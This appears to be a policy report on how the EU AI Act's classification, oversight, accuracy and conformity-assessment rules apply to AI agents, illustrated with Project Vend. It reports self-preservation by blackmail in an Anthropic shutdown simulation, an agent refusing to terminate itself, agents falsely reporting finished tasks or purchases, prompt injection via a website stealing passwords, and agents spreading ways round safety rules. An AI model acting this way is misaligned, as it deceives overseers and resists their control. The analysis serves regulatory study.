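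Claudius found suppliers for unusual requests and refused orders for dangerous goods, but it lost money. It sold metal cubes for less than they had cost and told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. When an employee pointed out that almost all its customers qualified for its 25% staff discount, it said it would end discount codes, but it offered them again within days. It once claimed to be a person and said it would deliver goods wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

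Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that a second phase went better. It used Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, and weeks with losses largely disappeared. Anthropic credits both the newer models and changes to the setup around them. Claudius could now see what each item had cost, and its instructions made it research prices and delivery times before quoting them. It still could not pay for anything, so a person had to check each purchase.

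In November 2025 Anthropic let reporters at the Wall Street Journal try the agent. According to the newspaper's own account, republished by To Vima, within days the agent had given away nearly all its stock, including a PlayStation 5 bought for "marketing purposes", and had ordered a live fish. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI kiosk agent bought a PlayStation 5, ordered a live fish* reports losses of more than $1,000 over three weeks. A person approved orders at first, but the agent could later spend up to $80 at a time without approval, according to Briefly's *Anthropic's Advanced New AI Tries to Run Vending Machine*. The customers and permissions both differed from those in Anthropic's office, so this was not a controlled comparison, but it does show that an agent's good record in one office guarantees little about how it will perform in another.

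By June 2026 Andon Labs had agents running a shop in San Francisco and a café in Sweden. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that when the café needed a barista, the lead agent advertised the job, screened applications, interviewed candidates by phone and made offers. Andon Labs' chief executive, Lukas Petersson, said that humans could hardly run the original vending machine better than AI does. But when about 25 Fortune journalists tried one of the company's agents, it lost track of several orders, recorded purchases it had not made, and then ordered everything the night before the deadline.

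An agent that stocks a fridge is not high-risk under the AI Act. An agent running on the same software would be high-risk if it also screened job applicants, because recruitment is on the Annex III list.

### How the Act classifies agents

The Act has no separate category for agents, but its rules for models and systems apply to them. The European Commission explains in its FAQ that an agent typically contains a general-purpose model and counts as an AI system because it usually has some kind of interface. A model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive when the Commission considers whether to designate it as posing systemic risk. The Commission called its thinking on agents "only preliminary" and had invited bids for work on evaluating their safety.

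Nannini and colleagues sort agents into nine categories and list the laws likely to apply to each. Most of these agents share one design, a language model that calls tools, but their legal treatment differs widely.

| Agent | Typical actions | High-risk under the AI Act? |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service | Answers queries, issues refunds | Only if it feeds into credit or insurance decisions |
| Recruitment | Ranks applicants, arranges interviews | Yes |
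| Coding | Writes, tests and deploys code | Not usually |
| Finance and accounting | Checks invoices, triggers payments | Only if it judges creditworthiness |
| Sales and marketing | Contacts customers, runs advertising | Not usually |
| Research | Searches for and summarises documents | Only if it feeds into high-risk decisions |
| IT operations | Restarts and repairs computer services | Only if it manages critical infrastructure |
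| Healthcare | Summarises records, suggests diagnoses | Yes, if it is a medical device that needs outside assessment |
| Personal assistant | Handles email, books travel | Not usually |

The high-risk categories are not based on how much damage an agent can do. A recruitment agent that can only read CVs is high-risk, while a coding agent that can delete a company's main database usually is not. Lawmakers designed Annex III to protect people whose jobs, benefits or liberty depend on a decision, whereas a company that loses its own database mostly harms itself. That reasoning is weaker when the agent can also access other people's systems.

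Providers of agents outside the high-risk categories have few safety duties. They must tell people when they are interacting with AI, and they must not supply systems that harmfully manipulate people or exploit their vulnerabilities. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers standalone software, but its requirements concern cybersecurity. The General Product Safety Regulation sets a general safety requirement for consumer goods, but Nannini and colleagues think it probably does not cover standalone software. They conclude that no EU law requires providers of these agents to ensure, before sale, that the agents will not hurt people in normal use.

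### What counts as accurate

High-risk agents face a different difficulty, which Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) examine article by article in *Regulating AI Agents*. Article 15 requires accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance in all three throughout the system's life. An accuracy requirement suits image recognition, because testers can compare the program's answers with labelled pictures. But an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance has to balance efficiency, fairness and local priorities, and no single allocation is correct. The consistency requirement does not help, because testers usually measure consistency by how much accuracy or robustness varies over time.

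An agent can also reach its goal by unacceptable means. In an Anthropic simulation that Gardhouse and colleagues describe, Claude had access to a company's emails and a broad goal, such as promoting American industry. When it learned from the emails that managers planned to shut it down, it threatened to reveal personal information unless they relented. A test that measured only progress towards the goal would not have detected the threat.

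Even when every step has a right answer, accuracy on single steps can mislead. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, its errors are independent, and it never corrects them. Its chance of completing a 50-step task without an error is

0.99^50 ≈ 0.61

Real agents catch some of their own mistakes, so the figure could be higher. But a provider that advertised 99% accuracy would tell a buyer little about how often its agent completes whole tasks.

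Many tasks still have parts that testers can check. Even if there is no exact answer to which drinks a shop should stock, a tester can count how often an agent sells below cost, invents an account number or records an order it has not placed. Article 15 allows such measures, and they would have caught many of Claudius's worst errors. No accuracy test could show whether a housing agent, or a human official, had struck the right balance.

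Gardhouse and colleagues consider robustness the most useful of these concepts because it concerns whether behaviour stays stable as conditions change. But the Act mainly describes robustness as resistance to technical faults, and gives backups and fail-safe plans as examples. Those measures help when a component breaks, but an agent can pursue a goal in the wrong way even when every component works.

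The Act's list of cyberattacks has a similar gap. It includes poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model err, but not a series of harmless-looking actions that add up to an attack. In one case, instructions hidden in a website led Google's Antigravity agent to steal a user's passwords and code. The list is not exhaustive, so a regulator could still require protection against such attacks.

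Testers cannot try every course of action an agent might take. Nannini and colleagues point out that an agent with k tools can take up to k^n paths through a task of n steps. Ten tools and eight steps give 100 million paths, and two more tools raise the total to about 430 million. Most of these would be pointless, so testers can concentrate on the plausible ones, but users think of things that testers do not. For example, an Anthropic engineer asked Claudius to lock in a price for a large quantity of onions to be bought in January. Claudius was ready to agree until another employee mentioned that a 1958 American law bans such contracts.

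### Stopping an agent in time

Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can understand, monitor and override it, and stop it in a safe state. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that this is feasible for many agents. An agent may act too quickly and too often for a person to follow. An automatic shutdown works only if someone has specified its triggers in advance. Engineers can restore a database from a backup, but some actions, such as sending an email, cannot be undone. If a person has to approve every step, the agent saves little work.

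Nannini and colleagues would therefore match the form of oversight to the action. A person could review harmless steps afterwards, but would have to approve irreversible ones in advance if the risk would otherwise be unacceptable. While waiting for approval, the agent could continue with tasks that don't depend on it. For example, a recruitment agent could keep arranging interviews while a manager considered a rejection letter.

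They also argue that the provider must enforce these limits outside the model. Telling a model not to delete files is not a security control, because the model may ignore the instruction or an attacker may override it. If an agent's job is to summarise emails, its connection to the mailbox should let it read messages but not send or delete them. Anthropic applied this principle in the second phase of its shop by withholding any means of payment.

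The same reasoning applies to the stop button. A Fortune journalist asked Andon Labs' agent to terminate itself and hand control to a human, and it refused. Refusing may be right when the request comes from a customer with no authority over the agent, but it would be a serious fault if the person responsible for the agent had asked. A switch that cuts the agent's access to its tools works whether or not the agent cooperates.

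Supervisors also need records that do not depend on the agent's own account. Nannini and colleagues cite a study by Shapira and others in which agents reported finishing tasks when the state of the underlying computer showed they had not. Fortune's journalists had the same problem with their orders.

The Act places most of the duties on the provider, although the deployer often decides which tools the agent gets. Gardhouse and colleagues think deployers may not have to carry out the oversight measures that the provider designs. Deployers may have to do more than that, because Article 26 requires them to take technical and organisational measures to follow the provider's instructions, and those instructions could require approval for particular actions. A deployer can still grant the agent broad permissions that the instructions do not address.

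### Drift without an update

An agent can change after release without anybody updating it. Nannini and colleagues try to distinguish between the adaptation a provider should expect and a substantial modification, which requires a new conformity assessment.

A recruitment agent may choose among tools that its provider has documented, look up job descriptions, or adapt to earlier messages in the same conversation. This is expected adaptation if the provider tested it and included it in the original assessment. Retraining that the assessment did not cover may be a substantial modification, as with the CV-ranking program. Memory is harder to classify. The agent might keep notes on which candidates each manager preferred, and after six months those notes might lead it to mark down older applicants, even though its model, software and stated purpose had not changed since it was sold.

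The Commission's general test for modified products requires a distinct change, after which somebody supplies the product again. This product changed gradually, and nobody supplied it again. Nannini and colleagues call this mismatch the deepest structural tension in the current framework.

An agent's responses to the same request may vary by chance, which makes drift harder to detect. When Claudius resumed offering discounts, the cause could have been its notes, renewed pressure from customers or chance. To tell these causes apart, Nannini and colleagues recommend saving versions of the agent's memory, tools and rules at set intervals. The provider would compare the agent's behaviour with the results of the original assessment and reassess it if the difference exceeded a set limit.

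An April 2026 paper concludes that providers cannot currently place a high-risk agent on the EU market if they cannot trace how its behaviour drifts, because they cannot show that it still meets the requirements on oversight, accuracy, robustness and logging. Those requirements were due to apply that August. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, so providers have longer to solve the problem.

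The conclusion follows from the text of the Act, but it does not rule out every high-risk agent. A provider could fix the list of tools, keep the same version of the model and erase the agent's notes after each vacancy. This would leave much less drift to trace, but the agent would also lose anything useful it had learned from managers.

### Toolmakers and divided responsibility

An agent's tools often come from companies that have no role under the Act. The operator of a database or booking service, for example, normally provides neither a general-purpose model nor an AI system. Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with its suppliers about the information and technical access it needs. But an agent may pick a tool from an online registry while it is working, and the agent's provider cannot already have an agreement with a supplier it didn't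 know about. The conformity assessment may then describe tools the agent no longer uses.

Unlike CE-marked machine parts, most online tools come with no assessment that the provider can rely on. The provider can limit the agent to tools the provider has checked, which is sensible for high-risk uses but removes some of the flexibility customers want.

Gardhouse and colleagues describe the wider difficulty as a *many-hands problem*, in which several parties share control and none has full information. Suppose a recruitment agent rejects qualified applicants because an outside service that checks degrees returned bad data. One company trained the model, another built the agent, an employer chose the degree-checking service, and a fourth company runs that service. The AI Office supervises the model, and a national authority normally supervises the agent unless one company made both. The Act gives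 neither regulator authority over the degree-checking service.

The Digital Omnibus made some of the necessary cooperation compulsory. When a customer becomes the provider by adapting a system for high-risk use, the original provider must supply documentation, describe known failures and give access for testing. These duties don't apply if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody should adapt the system for such use.

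*Mind The Gap* (2026) goes further and argues that the distinction between provider and deployer no longer holds when a company takes an open model, adds software that lets it act repeatedly, and connects it to a live database. This overstates the problem, because a company that builds a system for its own use is both its provider and its deployer.

It is harder to say who becomes responsible when one company changes another's agent. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) attributes this partly to the unclear boundary between a model and a system. It reports a proposal by Hacker and Holweg that would treat new standing instructions as an insubstantial change and retraining a model with human feedback as a substantial one. Anthropic's experience with Claudius suggests that new instructions can also change an agent substantially. Making Claudius follow set procedures was among the changes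 that helped most, and it required only new instructions.

Gardhouse and colleagues trace these difficulties to what they call *artefact-centric* regulation, which focuses on discrete technical objects such as models or systems. This approach assumes that officials can identify an object's risks, attribute them to particular companies and reduce them by changing the object. But an agent's risks also depend on its permissions, its tools and the people it deals with. Gardhouse and colleagues therefore want regulators to look at those surroundings and use the laws that already govern them, including contract law, tort law and financial regulation. For example, a bank that has to watch for fraud can stop a suspicious payment whether a person or an agent ordered it.

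### The case for the existing rules

Lawmakers anticipated systems that act and change, so the Act's definition of an AI system covers "varying levels of autonomy" and adaptiveness after release. Nannini and colleagues think lawmakers deliberately left out a special category for agents, because a definition based on what systems do will not need rewriting whenever engineers find a new way to build them.

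Article 9 also requires risk management to continue throughout a high-risk system's life, with regular reviews. The provider must consider foreseeable misuse, including misuse that results from interaction with other AI systems. For models with systemic risk, the Code of Practice requires providers to test the model with the tools and software that turn it into an agent. A provider might have to give the agent a long task, such as handling customers' requests, and watch how it behaves as conditions change. Gardhouse and colleagues, who criticise much of the Act, call the Code's approach to performance comparatively comprehensive and adaptive.

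These rules address the complaint that the Act regulates only static software, but they leave gaps once a system is in use. Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information. A model's developer can test it with typical tools but does not know which accounts a customer will connect. The Code's safeguards also work better against a single harmful request than against a long series of actions that each look harmless.

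The most serious remaining objection is that the rules don't account for how much access an ordinary agent has. The high-risk rules depend on the system's purpose and the systemic-risk rules on the model's capabilities, so neither set of duties increases when a deployer gives a coding agent control of a live database. Product law could account for access. EU rules on pressure equipment grade vessels partly by pressure and volume, and lawmakers could grade agents by whether they can spend money, delete data or run code on other computers. However, the duties would have to change with the agent's permissions and fall partly on the deployer who grants them.

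### Agents from different providers

Several agents can cause harm together even when each one passes its own tests. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations, which found that adaptive pricing algorithms had learned to collude and raise margins at drivers' expense. Testing one station's software would not have revealed this, because the higher prices depended on how competitors' software responded. Article 15 requires resilience to errors arising from interaction with other systems, but a provider may not consider software faulty when it raises its owner's profits.

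Nannini and colleagues also warn that an attack on one agent can spread to others through the messages they exchange, that agents can signal to one another in ways people do not notice, and that an attacker can divide a task so that each agent's part looks harmless. In the study by Shapira and others, one compromised agent taught others to get around safety rules. Securing each agent separately does not prevent these problems, so somebody has to control the messages between them.

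Adding an agent to supervise another may not help either. In the second phase of its trial, Anthropic gave Claudius an AI chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. Anthropic noted that both agents used the same model and shared many of its weaknesses. The Decoder reports that at the Wall Street Journal, both agents accepted a fake board resolution.

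Combining agents also makes it harder to decide what to assess. If a lead agent assigns work to three others, the provider might have one AI system or four, depending partly on whether it also sells the three separately. The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 address some combined systems. But when a buyer's purchasing agent negotiates with agents from five suppliers, no provider designed the combination, and it may last only a few minutes.

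Article 72 requires the provider of a high-risk system to monitor how the system interacts with other AI systems where relevant, but the provider cannot compel other companies to share their records. OpenAI controlled all the agents that coordinated in the Hugging Face intrusion, but after a failure involving agents from six companies, each company would have only part of the evidence, and it might be unclear which of them had to report the failure. Gardhouse and colleagues suggest that the AI Office or another central body pool the information that companies already have to provide. This would help investigators find patterns that no single company can see. However, the Act requires automatic logs only from high-risk systems, and most purchasing and pricing agents are not high-risk.

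## May 2026: the Commission's test for the intended purpose of general-purpose systems

An agent or chat assistant's intended purpose determines whether it has to meet the AI Act's high-risk requirements, and a company that sells a general assistant may describe its purpose as helping with almost anything. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, explain how to classify such a system; the key passage is paragraph 12.

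The guidelines are not binding, but national authorities will probably start from them. A company that classifies its system differently will need a documented reason, as Secure Privacy notes in *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026*. The Commission took comments until 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year, but had apparently not adopted one by early December. Uuk's newsletter of 24 November covers other Commission work on high-risk systems but mentions no final guidelines, so it is not yet clear which objections the Commission will accept. The requirements for recruitment and the other Annex III uses do not apply until December 2027.

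### What paragraph 12 requires

Article 3(12) of the Act defines intended purpose as the use the provider intends, as specified in its instructions, sales material, statements and technical documentation. Under paragraph 12, an authority reads these together with the provider's contracts, terms of service and usage policy. If they present the system as broadly applicable, and do not consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses, the authority treats high-risk uses as part of the intended purpose. The system is then high-risk even if nobody has yet used it that way, because the provider must classify it before placing it on the market.

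The Commission adds that this applies "in particular" to high-risk uses that are feasible and reasonably foreseeable, given what the system can do. A provider can avoid the classification by excluding those uses, but excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's advertising or examples promote them. The provider must describe any limits "clearly, concretely, and coherently" in all its materials.

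Silence therefore counts against the provider, whereas the Council's 2021 proposal would have exempted general-purpose systems. An exclusion in the instructions would have been enough under the Council's 2022 drafts, but it now has to match everything else the provider tells its customers. Nannini and colleagues had taken a similar view a month earlier, writing that providers of agents should ask what deployers will do with the agent and which uses are foreseeable, not whether the technology itself is high-risk.

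### An employer asks a general assistant to rank applicants

Suppose a hotel manager in Lisbon pastes 200 CVs into a general chat assistant and asks for the ten best candidates for a receptionist job. The European Commission's *Employment*, a page of worked examples, classifies a tool that ranks candidates for recruiters as high-risk, even if the recruiter can override the ranking. It exempts a tool that only organises CVs in a searchable database or schedules interviews. A tool that helps applicants improve their own CVs is outside the category, because the applicant controls it and the employer is not involved.

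A general assistant can do all of these things, so the manager's request alone does not determine who is responsible. Responsibility also depends on Article 25(1), under which a deployer or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system or substantially modifies it. It also becomes the provider if it makes a system high-risk by changing its intended purpose, even if the system is a general-purpose one.

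Suppose first that the assistant's website promises help with any task at work and its terms do not mention recruitment. Under paragraph 12, the assistant was high-risk from the day it went on sale, and the company that sells it is the provider. Ranking applicants was already part of the intended purpose, so the hotel has not changed that purpose and is only a deployer. The hotel has to follow the provider's instructions, although the company may have written none for recruitment. The purpose also includes exam grading, credit scoring and every other Annex III use that the company has not excluded, and each needs its own tests and data.

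Suppose the terms prohibit recruitment decisions, but an advertisement shows a manager asking the assistant for a shortlist. The company is still the provider despite the disclaimer. The hotel has broken the terms, which may matter under its contract, but it has used the assistant for a purpose the company promoted. Its position is less secure than when the terms did not mention recruitment decisions, because a court might give more weight to the disclaimer. The hotel could then become the provider, and a manager who had seen only the advertisement would have had no warning.

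The answer changes if the company excludes recruitment consistently. In this version, its terms, instructions and advertising all rule out evaluating job applicants. It has also trained the assistant to refuse, and it closes the accounts of customers who persist. The manager gets round the refusal by calling the CVs "profiles" and asking which ones would suit a hotel. The assistant was not high-risk when the company sold it, so if anyone is now the provider of a high-risk system, it is the hotel. Paragraph 12 concerns how the provider describes the limits, so it does not require the refusals or the account closures, though they would help to show that the exclusion was genuine.

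### Whether a prompt can change the purpose

It is uncertain whether one request is enough to make the hotel a provider. Under Article 3(12), the intended purpose comes from documents such as instructions and sales material, and the manager has written none. The request might count only as reasonably foreseeable misuse. If so, the assistant did not become high-risk, and nobody has a provider's duties for the ranking. The hotel would also have no deployer's duties under Article 26, which apply only to high-risk systems. The applicants would have to rely on equality and data protection law.

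A hotel chain would much more clearly give the assistant a new purpose if it saved ranking instructions, connected the assistant to its applications inbox and told every manager to use it. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which could settle how to distinguish misuse from a change of purpose. Bertuzzi warned in January 2025 that the concept of intended purpose could create significant risk for companies that do not track how their staff use AI. The hotel's owners, for example, might not know that a manager had made them a provider.

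### What the original provider owes

A hotel that becomes the provider has the same duties as the maker of a dedicated CV-ranking program, but it can do little to meet them without help from the company that built the assistant. Under Article 25(2), as amended by the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), that company stops being the provider of the specific system but must still give the hotel documentation, warnings about known failures and access for testing.

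Under paragraph 12, a company selling a general assistant must clearly exclude high-risk uses to avoid being the provider itself. Almost the same words can free it from the duty to cooperate, because Article 25(2) exempts companies that clearly rule out high-risk adaptation. The hotel is therefore most likely to become the provider when it has no right under Article 25(2) to the information it needs.

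The hotel could instead ask for the written supplier agreement that Article 25(4) requires. That paragraph has no exemption for suppliers that ruled out high-risk use. But the company could reply that it never agreed to supply anything for recruitment, and a customer that has broken its terms is in a weak position to demand an agreement.

The duty to cooperate is more useful for narrow systems. Suppose a hotel buys a program that sorts customer complaints by urgency, then adapts it to sort job applications by suitability. The program was not high-risk when sold, because its maker never presented it as broadly applicable and its documents do not mention high-risk uses. The hotel becomes the provider, and the maker has to help because it did not exclude high-risk uses.

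### Linked systems count as one

The hotel might also divide the work among several programs. One extracts qualifications and dates from the CVs, another compares them with the job description, and the general assistant writes an assessment of each applicant. On its own, the extraction program might be exempt as a narrow procedural tool. But under paragraph 75 of the draft, an authority would treat all three as a single high-risk system because together they materially influence a decision about an individual. The rule also applies to agents that work together through linked actions. The European Commission wants to stop providers from avoiding the high-risk requirements by splitting a system into parts that look harmless. A separate program that only schedules interviews would remain exempt, provided its output did not affect the assessment.

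A lawyer quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons calls this particularly helpful for agents, whose functions are often spread over several modules. It resembles the rule for machines built from CE-marked parts, except that paragraph 75 does not identify the provider when a customer links programs from three companies. The customer is the natural candidate because it chose the combination and its purpose.

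BSA, the software companies' trade association, argues in *Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk Systems Abandon AI Act's Risk-Based Approach* (2026) that the maker of a low-risk program could acquire high-risk duties because a company further down the supply chain built the program into a high-risk tool. Paragraph 90 gives this concern some basis, since a program that performs only a narrow task loses its exemption, and is itself high-risk, if it forms part of such a combination. The Commission could resolve this by stating that the duties for a combined system fall on whoever combined the parts.

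The draft also does not explain where the combined system ends and the next one begins, as the law firm Slaughter and May points out in a September 2026 briefing, *The EU AI Act*. The assistant may connect to the hotel's email, calendar and staff database. The more of these count as part of the system, the more the provider has to document, log and monitor.

### Who defines the purpose

Lawyers and companies disagree about how much paragraph 12 changes. DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) starts from the premise that the user of a tool such as ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot decides what to do with it. On this view, the user defines the intended purpose and may take on a provider's duties under Article 25. This describes the hotel well when the company has consistently excluded recruitment, but not when the terms are silent. Article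 3(12) refers to the use the provider intends, and the Commission repeats this in paragraph 77.

DLA Piper also acknowledges that paragraph 12 complicates its view. It thinks the draft effectively presumes that broadly marketed assistants have high-risk purposes, and that providers may find this presumption hard to rebut. Many providers advertise their products for recruitment, legal research and decisions by public bodies, all of which relate to areas listed in Annex III.

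BSA argues that the Commission has turned a test of purpose into a test of capability. It says the distinction between general-purpose and high-risk systems would disappear under this test, because general-purpose systems can do many things and no provider can technically block every foreseeable high-risk use. BSA adds that Article 25 already makes the customer who changes a system's purpose solely responsible. It wants the Commission to delete the sentence about feasible and reasonably foreseeable uses.

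This overstates what the draft requires, because a provider has to exclude high-risk uses, not make them impossible. In a footnote on recruitment, the Commission also rejects a test based only on capability, saying that a system for comparing tenders is not high-risk just because it could in theory evaluate a self-employed bidder. Article 25 does not settle the dispute either, since it applies when somebody changes the purpose, while paragraph 12 concerns the original purpose. Even the deletion would achieve little, because the rule that silence counts against the provider is in the preceding sentence.

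Providers have a better argument in the wording of the Act. Article 3(12) refers to the use "as specified" in the provider's materials, and a website that promises help with everything does not clearly specify the ranking of job applicants. A court might accept that an advertisement aimed at recruiters defines a purpose but refuse to infer one from silence. The company would then still be the provider if its advertising contradicted its disclaimer, but perhaps not if its terms did not mention recruitment.

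### Restoring the purpose or rewarding the wording

Paragraph 12 restores part of the link between purpose and risk. A company that advertises to recruiters has to meet the requirements for recruitment, and a company that does not want to do the testing has to tell its customers so. Many providers would probably exclude high-risk uses from their general assistant and sell a separate product for recruitment. The hotel could then buy a product designed for that known task.

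Under this approach, providers can also avoid high-risk duties through careful drafting. The law firm Wilson Sonsini, in its WSGR Data Advisor, advises them to avoid language that promotes high-risk uses in their promotional materials, contracts and instructions. Two companies could sell equally capable assistants to the same hotels, and if only one consistently excluded high-risk uses, only the other would have high-risk duties. Job applicants would face much the same risk whichever assistant a manager used to rank them.

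A provider that successfully excludes recruitment and the other listed uses also faces less scrutiny than one that relies on the exemption for narrow tasks. Its system is outside Annex III, so it does not have to document its reasoning or register the system. Nor does Article 9 require it to plan for managers who ignore the exclusion, since only providers of high-risk systems have to manage foreseeable misuse.

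The Commission could reduce this advantage by accepting an exclusion only if the provider takes reasonable steps to detect and stop breaches. Lawmakers took a similar approach elsewhere in the Digital Omnibus, which bans AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent. The ban covers systems intended for that purpose, as well as systems for which such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider has no adequate safeguards. The European Parliament and Council suggest that safeguards could include following up on misuse if the provider runs its system through a website.

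Recruitment would be harder to police. A request to compare 20 texts might come from a recruiter or from a magazine editor, and a filter strict enough to catch the manager's disguised request would block many harmless ones. A business account that uploads hundreds of CVs every week is easier to notice. If providers had to act on such patterns, they could not rely on the exclusion while knowingly serving customers who ignored it.

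## 2023 to 2026: technical standards and conformity assessment for systems without a fixed task

Before a company sells a general assistant without excluding high-risk uses, it has to show that the assistant meets the AI Act's requirements for those uses. Most providers will do this conformity assessment themselves. In October 2026, they had only one harmonised standard to use.

### Who assesses what under Article 43

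Article 43 sets the procedure according to what the system is for.

| System | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| Recruitment, education, credit and the other uses in points 2 to 8 of Annex III | The provider |
| Biometrics, such as face or emotion recognition | The provider or a notified body if the provider has fully applied the relevant standards; otherwise a notified body |
| AI in products such as medical devices | Whoever assesses the product under its own law, usually a notified body |
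| General-purpose models | Nobody; the Act requires no conformity assessment |

The wording for points 2 to 8, which Springlex reproduces, gives notified bodies no role. For biometrics, the choice of procedure depends on whether the provider has applied harmonised standards or *common specifications*, which are technical rules written by the Commission, according to the European Commission's *Article 43*. If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the biometric system, a market surveillance authority takes the place of the notified body.

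Missing standards affect providers differently. A company selling an emotion recognition system must pay for an outside assessment if no standard covers it. A company selling a CV-ranking program assesses itself either way, but without a standard it must also decide what the requirements mean.

Some product laws let manufacturers avoid assessment by a notified body if they follow harmonised standards. Under the Digital Omnibus, a manufacturer whose product contains high-risk AI can use that option only if it has also followed standards or common specifications covering all the AI requirements. Apart from this condition, adding AI does not require the manufacturer to use a notified body.

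A general assistant could be subject to several of these procedures. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, recruitment and emotion recognition could both count as part of its intended purpose if its provider has excluded neither. The provider could assess the recruitment use itself, but would probably need a notified body to assess the emotion recognition use.

The notified bodies also need the right expertise. The Digital Omnibus lists codes for the kinds of AI that a body can apply to assess. Generative AI has its own code, while "Agentic AI" shares one with other emerging technologies.

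### What an assessment can establish

Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* sets out three steps for the self-assessment. The provider checks that its quality management system complies with Article 17, which covers matters such as testing procedures and staff responsibilities. It then uses its technical documentation to judge whether the AI system meets the requirements. Finally, it checks that the system's development and planned monitoring match the documentation. Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, a notified body examines the quality system and the documentation, and keeps the quality system under surveillance afterwards. The body can demand further tests or run its own.

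Neither procedure requires anyone to predict the system's answer to every possible input, which would be impossible. Testers have to infer its behaviour from a sample. Suppose the provider of the CV-ranking program runs it on 3,000 applications and finds no serious errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is

(1 − p)^3000

The probability of seeing no serious errors in 3,000 test applications falls below 5% once the true error rate is above about 0.001. A provider whose program passes all 3,000 can therefore be fairly confident that it makes fewer than one serious error per 1,000 applications. In general, n tests without a failure support an upper limit of about 3/n on the failure rate.

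The calculation works only if the 3,000 applications are a random sample of those the program will receive. The provider can come close to that for junior accounting jobs in Germany. Nobody can draw a similar sample for a general assistant, because its future requests include tasks that users have not thought of yet. The provider could test 3,000 recruitment requests and learn little about how the assistant grades exams or handles a recruitment request that a manager phrases in an unusual way.

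Engineers also cannot check the assistant piece by piece, as they can an infusion pump's software. Pouget and Zuhdi compare most machine learning systems to the human body rather than to an engine, because nobody designed their workings by hand. They note that IEC 61508, the international safety standard for software, recommends against using AI where safety depends on it, because engineers cannot verify an AI system's parts in the same detail.

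An assessment of a general assistant can still establish that the provider tested the uses it named, recorded the results and assigned someone to deal with complaints. It can also prove that the assistant is unsafe, since one serious failure disproves a claim that such failures never happen. But an assessment that finds no failures is only weak evidence that the assistant is safe for uses nobody tested.

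### Two missed deadlines and one standard

In May 2023, a year before lawmakers adopted the AI Act, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, to write standards for high-risk AI. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, records that they missed the first deadline, in April 2025. The Commission revised its request that June and extended the deadline to August, which the two organisations also missed.

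By January 2026 only the draft on quality management had completed its public enquiry, the stage at which outsiders can comment. Nannini and colleagues list six other main drafts that had not reached that stage:

- risk management
- logging, transparency and human oversight
- accuracy and robustness
- cybersecurity
- the quality of datasets
- bias

To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided to publish six of the most delayed drafts directly after a positive vote at the enquiry stage. They aimed to finish by the end of 2026.

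The first standard, EN 18286, came out in July 2026, as CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced. It specifies how a provider of AI systems should run its quality management system. Some accounts date the standard to October, when the Official Journal cited it; Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* gives 14 October. The October date matters more legally because the presumption of conformity began then. The presumption still covers quality management but not the accuracy of a provider's system or the quality of its data.

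Delays are common in other fields too. The first standard for the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of connected products, appeared only on 18 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) reports that in October the Commission proposed reforms to speed up the standards system and give smaller companies a larger part in it. Slow committees therefore explain some of the delay to the AI standards. But the first AI standard took more than three years, whereas the first cybersecurity standard appeared about 19 months after the standards organisations accepted the request in April 2025.

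The public also has few ways to follow the work because the working drafts are confidential. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness. Openness matters more for AI standards than for lift standards because a standard on bias would influence how much unequal treatment a provider may accept.

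### A property, a test and a pass mark

A standard for a product's performance needs something to measure, a way to measure it and a result that counts as acceptable. The Commission's specification for HIV tests has all three. CEN and CENELEC also want requirements to be "objectively verifiable", meaning two competent testers should reach the same conclusion.

A standard for the CV-ranking program could include a test that compares the average scores of men and women on a fixed set of applications from equally qualified candidates. Pouget and Zuhdi suggest, as an example, that the Commission could require further investigation when scores consistently differ by 20% between protected groups. If men averaged 75 points and women 60, the program would reach that limit. They add that the limit might be much lower for access to medical services.

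Someone still has to set the numerical limits for risks to fundamental rights. CEN and CENELEC were reluctant to do so because they felt they had neither the expertise nor the authority. ANEC, which represents consumers in standardisation, and the digital rights group EDRi agreed that such decisions should stay within the democratic process. Pouget and Zuhdi therefore want the Commission to write guidance on the limits. That would give the limits more legitimacy, but the Commission would have to settle questions that courts usually decide case by case. The EU's Charter contains 50 rights, and there is no common scale for comparing violations of them.

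With a general assistant, it is also unclear which property to test and how to test it. One manager may ask for the ten best candidates, while another asks who would fit in with a young team. The assistant might treat older applicants fairly when answering the first request and badly when answering the second. A standard could prescribe 500 test requests, but providers could train their assistants to do well on those and leave others untested.

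Tests for agents are harder to design because the results depend on the agents' tools as well as their answers. The planned risk management standard requires providers to consider a system's autonomy, and Nannini and colleagues expect other drafts to address agents too. They also cite a report in which The Future Society concluded that the standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents".

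Standards bodies can make progress on narrower abilities. The supporting standards under development include methods for evaluating language processing and computer vision. A provider could use them to compare two versions of a translation tool, but a better translation score would not show that the same model ranks job applicants fairly.

### Process standards and performance standards

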